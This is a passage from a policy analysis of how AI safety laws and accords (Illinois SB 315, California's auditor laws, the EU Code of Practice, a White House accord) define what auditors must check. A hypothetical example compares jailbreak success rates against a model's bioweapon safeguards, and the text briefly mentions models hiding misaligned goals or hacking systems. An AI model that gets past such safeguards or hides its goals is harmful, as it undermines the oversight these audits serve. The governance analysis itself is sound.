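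However, if a regulator forces companies to act on whatever they find, they may stop looking. Coglianese and Lazer give an example. A firm sees a 10% chance that studying its production process will reveal a way to save $1 million. The study is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so it will go ahead if the study costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that the study will reveal a measure that benefits only the public, and that the regulator will force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The study's expected value becomes

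0.1 × $1 million − 0.1 × $2 million = −$100,000,

so the firm would rather not do it even if it were free.

An AI company has the same incentive if it must delay a model whenever its own tests reveal a dangerous capability. Karnofsky's answer, in defending Anthropic's revised policy, was to make the commitment less binding. Coglianese and Lazer instead suggest requiring companies both to plan and to follow through when they have too little reason to do either. The regulator must also be able to evaluate the data behind the plan independently. For frontier AI, auditors would have to examine the raw test results as well as the company's summary, and check whether the company had tested thoroughly enough to find a problem.

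Requirements for a plan can be vague or detailed. The Massachusetts regulations required "a good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals. The US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists eight matters that a firm's operating procedures must cover, including emergency shutdowns and equipment inspections. It also requires refresher training at least every three years. An inspector can easily notice a missing shutdown procedure, but must judge whether an effort was reasonable.

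Coglianese and Lazer warn that inspectors may enforce vague requirements arbitrarily, and that inspectors who have grown too close to a company can use the ambiguity to favour it. But very specific requirements remove the flexibility that makes this kind of regulation attractive.

Regulators can combine the approaches. The Department of Agriculture supplements HACCP with limits on *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. These limits are not enough on their own, because laboratories test only a few samples and companies must sometimes ship meat before the results arrive. Fixed capability tests could play a similar supporting role in AI audits.

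### Starting with principles and adding rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that policymakers begin regulating frontier AI mainly with principles, which are open-ended duties. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how companies comply, while governments urgently built their own expertise. The approach would probably become more rule-based over time, although a few requirements could be rules from the start.

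One of their examples of a principle is that frontier AI systems should be "safe and secure". One of their possible rules would require companies to evaluate each system for dangerous capabilities before release. That rule specifies when a company must test, but not which tests to run or how well the system must do. A stricter version would also name the test protocol.

Schuett and colleagues judge each requirement separately, using two sets of questions. Policymakers use the first set to decide the maximum level of detail for the requirement. They ask how well experts understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty matters, and how closely companies' interests match the public's.

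Whether a legislature, a regulator or a standards body should supply the detail depends on who has the expertise, who can update the requirement quickly enough, whose incentives fit the requirement's purpose, and whether the bodies above them can oversee the work. A legislature is usually the slowest to update a requirement, but standards bodies can also be slow if many participants have to agree.

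The right amount of detail will differ between requirements. Companies already know how to log access to model weights, and a log makes theft easier to detect, so a regulator could write a fairly detailed rule about this now. Researchers know much less about how to tell whether a model is hiding misaligned goals, and a detailed rule about that might force every company to rely on the same bad test.

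The criteria can also conflict within a single requirement. When a risk is poorly understood, they favour an open-ended duty, but a company whose interests differ from the public's may interpret that duty to suit itself. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier AI has both problems, which is why their proposal relies heavily on close oversight.

Rules can become less detailed over time. US nuclear regulators started with specific requirements for power plants and began moving towards principles in the 1990s. The requirements had failed to prevent major accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island, yet seemed too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the US military had developed the technology first, whereas AI companies know more than their regulators.

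An extension of the break-even example shows when it makes sense to wait before writing a detailed rule. Suppose the $10 million rule will either become obsolete after one year or last for four. With five audits a year, writing the rule now would yield a net gain of $10 million if it lasts and a net loss of $5 million if it doesn't. The regulator could instead spend a year auditing under an open-ended duty and then write the rule only if it still looked useful for the remaining three years, in which case the net gain would be $5 million.

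If *p* is the chance that the rule becomes obsolete after a year, the average gains in millions of dollars are

write now: 10(1 − *p*) − 5*p* = 10 − 15*p*

wait a year: 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 5*p*.

Waiting is better if *p* is above 50%. At 60%, writing the rule now would still gain $1 million on average, but waiting would gain $2 million, so a rule can be worth writing now and still be worth postponing. Waiting only helps if the regulator learns enough during the year to know whether the rule would last. It will learn little if auditors report only that each company complied, so auditors should also report how they interpreted the duty and what they tested.

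Someone has to turn a principle such as "safe and secure" into tests and thresholds, and if the regulator can't, the company will. This is roughly what happened when EY audited Facebook using Meta's definitions of the law's ambiguous terms.

Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators have limited expertise and information, but assume that they are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, because an official might recognise a weak safety test without being able to design a good one. Judging adequacy still takes expertise, though. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every food facility it oversaw, but a 2002 General Accounting Office report, cited by Coglianese and Lazer, found that they typically lacked the technical knowledge to evaluate HACCP plans.

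Outside auditors could provide some of the expertise a regulator lacks. But if the regulator can't tell a good audit from a bad one, companies have little reason to choose a demanding auditor. Schuett and colleagues also assume that frontier AI companies can cope with legal uncertainty, which is more plausible for a company with a large legal department than for a small newcomer.

Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if these assumptions are wrong. A regulator with little expertise would struggle to write good rules about model safety, but it could enforce simple rules about information. It could require companies to keep specified logs, report incidents by a fixed deadline, and give auditors access to test records and internal models, while leaving open how safe a model has to be. These rules would not make a model safe by themselves, but they would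 give auditors evidence for judging whether companies meet the open-ended duty and help the regulator decide which parts of it to specify later.

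## What AI laws and voluntary accords ask an auditor to determine

California, New York and Illinois all require the largest frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework, but only Illinois requires an independent audit of whether they follow it. California is setting up a licensing scheme for AI auditors, although no developer has to hire one. The EU divides its detailed requirements between a law, a code of practice and technical standards. The White House accord leaves almost all the detail to the companies that signed it.

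### Frameworks that companies write for themselves

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to explain how they set capability thresholds, what they do when a model reaches one, and how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The law sets no capability thresholds or minimum standard for safeguards, so each company writes most of the criteria it must meet.

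SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to check its compliance. Only the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties under the law, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. If the attorney general brought a case like the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a court might have to decide what an ambiguous clause in OpenAI's framework meant.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. DLA Piper (2026) sees the state laws as an emerging national standard for transparency about the most advanced models. But neither New York nor California has an equivalent of the Illinois audit, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. In both states, an outside reviewer must negotiate with the company for access.

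### What Illinois auditors must decide

Illinois added an audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documenting how companies manage risk to demonstrating that their processes work. The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million.

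From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire a third party every year for an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". "This Section" is Section 10, on frameworks, so the required audit does not cover the whole Act. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations, and Crowell & Moring describe one that examines model risks and mitigations. Both descriptions are broader than the text. For example, the required audit does not cover the duty to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, which would be easy to audit, because that duty is in Section 15.

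Some of the requirements in Section 10 are precise. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. For each new model, it must publish a transparency report with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. An auditor could check much of this from the company's website.

A company's central duty is to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that covers ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the security of model weights and risks from internal use. The company decides what to promise on each topic, so an auditor could be checking anything from a two-person approval rule to a vague promise of "appropriate" protection.

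One of the ten matters is how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy a model. The company does this review itself, and the auditor only has to establish that the review followed the company's framework.

The auditor must report whether the company has "substantially complied" with Section 10, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. The Act defines neither substantial compliance nor internal controls. Assessing controls takes the auditor a little beyond individual promises. For example, an auditor might find that a company met every deadline last year only because one manager kept chasing colleagues. However, a company can have effective controls for enforcing a weak safeguard.

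Section 10 can also indirectly lead auditors to assess whether safeguards are adequate. It prohibits "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or the company's management of it, and auditors must check compliance with this prohibition. If a company has announced that its safeguards prevent misuse, an auditor can hardly decide whether the announcement is misleading without examining how well the safeguards work. The Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so the auditor would mostly judge whether the company's evidence supported its claims. Auditors might interpret the prohibition more narrowly, and companies could avoid this scrutiny by claiming less.

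SB 315 therefore requires a compliance review. It also permits an adequacy review, since the required contents of the report are a minimum. But the auditor's right of access is to "all materials reasonably necessary" for its obligations under the Act, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, so a company could refuse to hand over records that only an adequacy review would need.

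The access right also refers to "materials" and does not expressly mention interviewing staff, querying a model or testing a live system. An auditor could argue that assessing a control sometimes requires trying it out, but the company might disagree. The company may also insist that the auditor work on its premises, and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits reduce the risk of leaks, but they would slow down an auditor who had to check hundreds of access records against a log.

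The Act is even less clear about how strong the auditor's conclusion must be. It requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but doesn't name a standard or specify reasonable or limited assurance. Readers will have to use the audit report's description of its methodology and the information the auditor reviewed to judge how much work supports a finding of substantial compliance.

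The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. If these officials ask for the report, the Act entitles them only to a version with permitted redactions. The company can redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must say what kind of information it removed and why.

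The company also chooses and pays the auditor. The two must not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee must not depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. A large accounting firm could meet this requirement by hiring a few specialists.

The first audits may reveal very little. Under SB 315, the duties to have a framework and to hire an auditor begin on the same day, so an auditor who starts in January 2028 will have almost no record of compliance to examine. Section 10 requires companies to hire an auditor every year but sets no deadline for finishing the audit.

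### California's register of auditors

Two California laws enacted on 9 September 2026 regulate auditors but do not require audits. The first, AB 1405 (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. After that, only registered auditors may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law.

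AB 1405 doesn't specify what counts as safe. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and there may be few for frontier models. Its rules on independence are stricter than those in Illinois. For example, an auditor may not audit its own work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was an employee of the company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

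The law's most useful rule for judging an audit's scope requires the report to describe "any material gaps" in the evidence, systems or access available to the auditor, and anything within the scope that the auditor did not assess. If a company refused to let an auditor interview its security staff, the auditor would have to record a material gap.

However, the disclosure rule may not require an auditor to list internal use of a model as a limitation if the auditor and the company agreed at the outset to exclude it from the scope. A reader would then learn of the exclusion only by noticing that the description of the scope doesn't mention internal use. The report goes to the audited company, which has no duty under AB 1405 to publish it. Licensed accountants may follow their own profession's reporting standards instead, provided they cover the same subjects.

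The second law is SB 813, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must develop criteria for designating some auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). An IVO needs "demonstrated expertise" in assessing AI systems' risks and identifying the metrics and methods for doing so. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, metrics and methodologies.

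An IVO could therefore carry out an adequacy review, but SB 813 does not require one or guarantee the access needed for one. The bill states that no developer has to engage an IVO. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report summarising its standards and methods, but not the results of its audits. The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary and flexible.

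Earlier versions of the bill would have given auditors' conclusions more legal weight. In the first, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer sued over injury or property damage would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The final law says only that an audit done to a standard identified under the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

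*SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) analyses a later version of the bill, from June 2026, which replaced the attorney general with a state commission. The commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" for checking compliance with state law and an "advanced safety standard" for judging whether a system's risk was appropriate and its safeguards adequate. The advanced standard would have given adequacy reviews a public criterion that neither the company nor its auditor had set. The legislature removed both standards and the commission before passing the bill.

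### Should verifiers compete?

Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored SB 813. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, wants governments to set the outcomes that AI systems must achieve and license private verifiers to check whether they do. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar scheme in 2023. In Fathom's version, developers could choose whether to take part, and those that did would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to ensure the government's outcomes could lose its licence.

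The proposal is meant to spare regulators from having to be precise about something they don't understand well. Elected officials would decide how much risk to accept, and specialists would work out how to measure it. Verifiers could replace an outdated test without waiting for a new law, and competition would give them a reason to develop better ones.

In *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl objects that verifiers would compete on speed and cost instead. He compares them with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if one agency withheld the top rating, the bank could go to another. The government had certified the agencies, but the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened their survival.

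His argument depends on the size and timing of the penalty. Suppose a verifier makes a profit of $2 million a year from a client that will leave if it gets a strict verdict. A lenient verdict raises the chance of an accident that year by one percentage point, and an accident would cost the verifier a licence worth $50 million. Leniency then has an expected cost of

0.01 × $50 million = $0.5 million,

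so the verifier earns more by keeping the client. But if the regulator repeated some of the verifier's tests and had a 5% chance each year of catching a lenient verdict and withdrawing the licence, that would add $2.5 million to the expected cost. The verifier would then do better to be strict. This only works if the regulator can tell a lenient verdict from a reasonable one and is willing to withdraw the licence. Scholl gives reasons to doubt the second condition, since governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms.

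Assigning verifiers at random would stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. That claim seems too strong, because a regulator could assign more work to verifiers that found faults others had missed. But the regulator would have to measure the quality of their work, which again requires expertise the scheme was meant to make less necessary.

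SB 813 as enacted is a weak test of either view. California sets no outcomes for verifiers to meet, and developers get little legal benefit from hiring one. Companies therefore have less reason than under Fathom's proposal to hire a verifier or to look for a lenient one. A company that does want a verifier can compare the methods that verifiers propose and choose the least demanding.

### Layers of detail in the EU

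The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks" and to evaluate the models using protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold.

A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into more detailed commitments. A company can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance until European standards bodies produce a harmonised standard, a technical standard written to support an EU law. A company that meets such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Under the Code, the company still defines its own levels of risk and decides which are acceptable, so here too it writes part of the criterion.

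Outsiders have a different job under the Code than in Illinois. Independent external evaluators test the model, usually before release, but the Code doesn't require an outside auditor to decide whether the company kept its commitments. The European Commission's AI Office is responsible for supervision and can evaluate models itself or appoint experts to do so. By contrast, the EU's platform auditors have to decide whether each platform complied with its due diligence duties under the Digital Services Act.

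The Code's most testable requirement on external evaluation is that a company arrange one. A company may go without only if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if it can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. An assessor could establish fairly firmly that the company had appointed an evaluator, or had tried to, by reading the contract or checking the dates of the call. It would take more judgement to decide whether the evaluator was "adequately qualified" or whether the new model was similarly safe.

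The duty closest to a general adequacy review is also the hardest to test. It requires companies to arrange internal and, "as appropriate", external assurance that their processes for managing systemic risk are adequate. A company that commissioned no external assurance could reply that none was appropriate, so an assessor could report this but would struggle to call it a breach.

The Code is more specific than SB 315 about model access. After release, companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too. Comparing the versions with and without safeguards lets an evaluator measure the safeguards' effect. But "adequate" is open to dispute, and a company might consider two evaluators enough.

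The AI Office receives the company's report on each model, along with any available reports from external evaluators. Companies give the public only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

### An accord without a test

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is one page long and not legally binding. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company will work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". A committee of independent directors will receive the findings and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

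"As intended" makes the company's intention the criterion. A filter designed to block 50 known dangerous questions is operating as intended if it blocks all 50, even if a slightly reworded question gets through. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor giving reasonable assurance would also evaluate the design of the controls relevant to the subject under review. A signatory could ask its auditor to do the same, but the accord doesn't require it.

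Other parts of the accord are more demanding. The controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This specifies an outcome, so an auditor could reasonably ask whether any model had broken into a system during the year. If one had, the company would find it hard to claim that its controls were working. The accord also covers cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but specifies no outcome for them.

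The choice between an "auditor or evaluator" also affects what gets examined. An evaluator might only test a model for a few weeks, while an auditor might only inspect the company's monitoring records. The National Law Review points out that the accord doesn't specify auditor qualifications, testing methods or reporting requirements, and doesn't require companies to publish the results. It also doesn't guarantee access. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common government-appointed auditor.

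Some of these gaps may close soon. OpenAI has since appointed four outside assessors, on differing terms, and the signatories have agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by the end of January 2027. According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". President Trump has set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from its announcement on 4 October, the report is due just after the companies' standards.

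Federal audit proposals were already circulating before the accord. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) analyses a framework for federal regulation that OpenAI published in June, the same week as a bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act. Anthropic's proposal from the same month, quoted in the California committee's analysis, comes closest to a mandatory adequacy review. Under it, evaluators would see unredacted risk reports and the developer's most capable models, then publish their views on each report's rigour and whether they disagreed with its risk assessment.

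Anthropic's proposal would require these reviews regularly, whereas its own policy requires them only for highly capable models with significantly redacted reports. This fits Anthropic's argument that companies can accept stricter duties when their competitors must do the same.

The federal government also vets some models before release, but it has kept the criteria secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that only a select group of companies would know the details. Even if the framework is very precise, outsiders wouldn't know what a favourable result meant.

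A federal audit law could also change the Illinois audit, because SB 315 lets a company comply by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. The conditions include requiring independent third-party audits and having rules on reporting incidents. The accord seems unlikely to qualify because it has no incident-reporting rules.

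### Do the safeguards against misuse work?

Suppose a company promises in its framework that its staff will make 500 attempts to bypass a model's safeguards and get help with a biological weapon, and that it will release the model only if at most 5% succeed. The staff succeed 15 times, or 3%, and the company releases the model. Outside specialists with a month to prepare would succeed 40% of the time.

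An Illinois auditor has the broadest remit because the audit covers all ten matters in the framework, but on this question it may look at only one promise. It can read the records of the 500 attempts, confirm the 3% and report with some confidence that the company complied. It has no duty to find out about the 40%. If the company had also announced that its safeguards "reliably prevent" misuse, the auditor would have to ask what evidence the company had for that claim. Staff tests alone might make the claim reasonable, but an internal warning that specialists could do much better would make it look misleading.

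An evaluator working under the EU's Code has a narrower subject, one model and one risk, but it can study that subject in more depth by trying to defeat the safeguards itself. With enough time and skill, it could report, for example, that it got past them in 40% of attempts. This is the most informative finding available under any of the regimes, though the public may never see it. The company, not the evaluator, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and the AI Office can challenge that decision.

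In California, the answer would depend on which verifier the company hired and what they agreed. An IVO could propose tests by specialists and find the 40%, or run standard questions and find almost nothing. A registered auditor checking compliance with SB 53 might stop at the staff's 3%. AB 1405 would require the auditor to disclose the lack of specialist testing only if such testing was within the agreed scope or its absence left a material gap in the evidence.

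Under the White House accord, an auditor could report that the safeguards worked as intended if the company had designed them to stop ordinary users. An evaluator with access to the model might discover the 40%, but would report it to the company's directors, who could keep it private. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require an auditor to answer at all.

| Regime | Who sets the criterion | How precise it is | What an outsider must conclude | Guaranteed access | What becomes public |
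|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Mostly the company, on subjects listed in law | Varies with the framework | Nothing, since neither requires an audit | None for private auditors | Company frameworks and transparency reports |
| SB 315 | Mostly the company, plus some fixed duties | Precise on publication, variable on safeguards | Whether the company substantially complied, with an assessment of its controls | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | Summary and redacted audit report |
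| SB 813 | The verifier proposes its own metrics | Depends on the verifier | Nothing, since using a verifier is voluntary | None | The state's designation criteria; no audit results required |
| AB 1405 | Whatever state law the audit concerns, plus industry standards where available | Precise on the report's contents, not on safety | The results, any deficiencies and the audit's limitations, if a company commissions one | None, but the auditor must disclose material gaps | The register; no audit reports required |
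| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Legislators, the Code's drafters and the company | Fairly precise on appointing evaluators, vague on adequacy | Results of model tests, with no overall verdict on compliance | Model versions and chains of thought after release, with exceptions | Summaries where necessary to address systemic risk |
| White House accord | The company | Very low | Whether controls are operating as intended | None stated | Nothing required |
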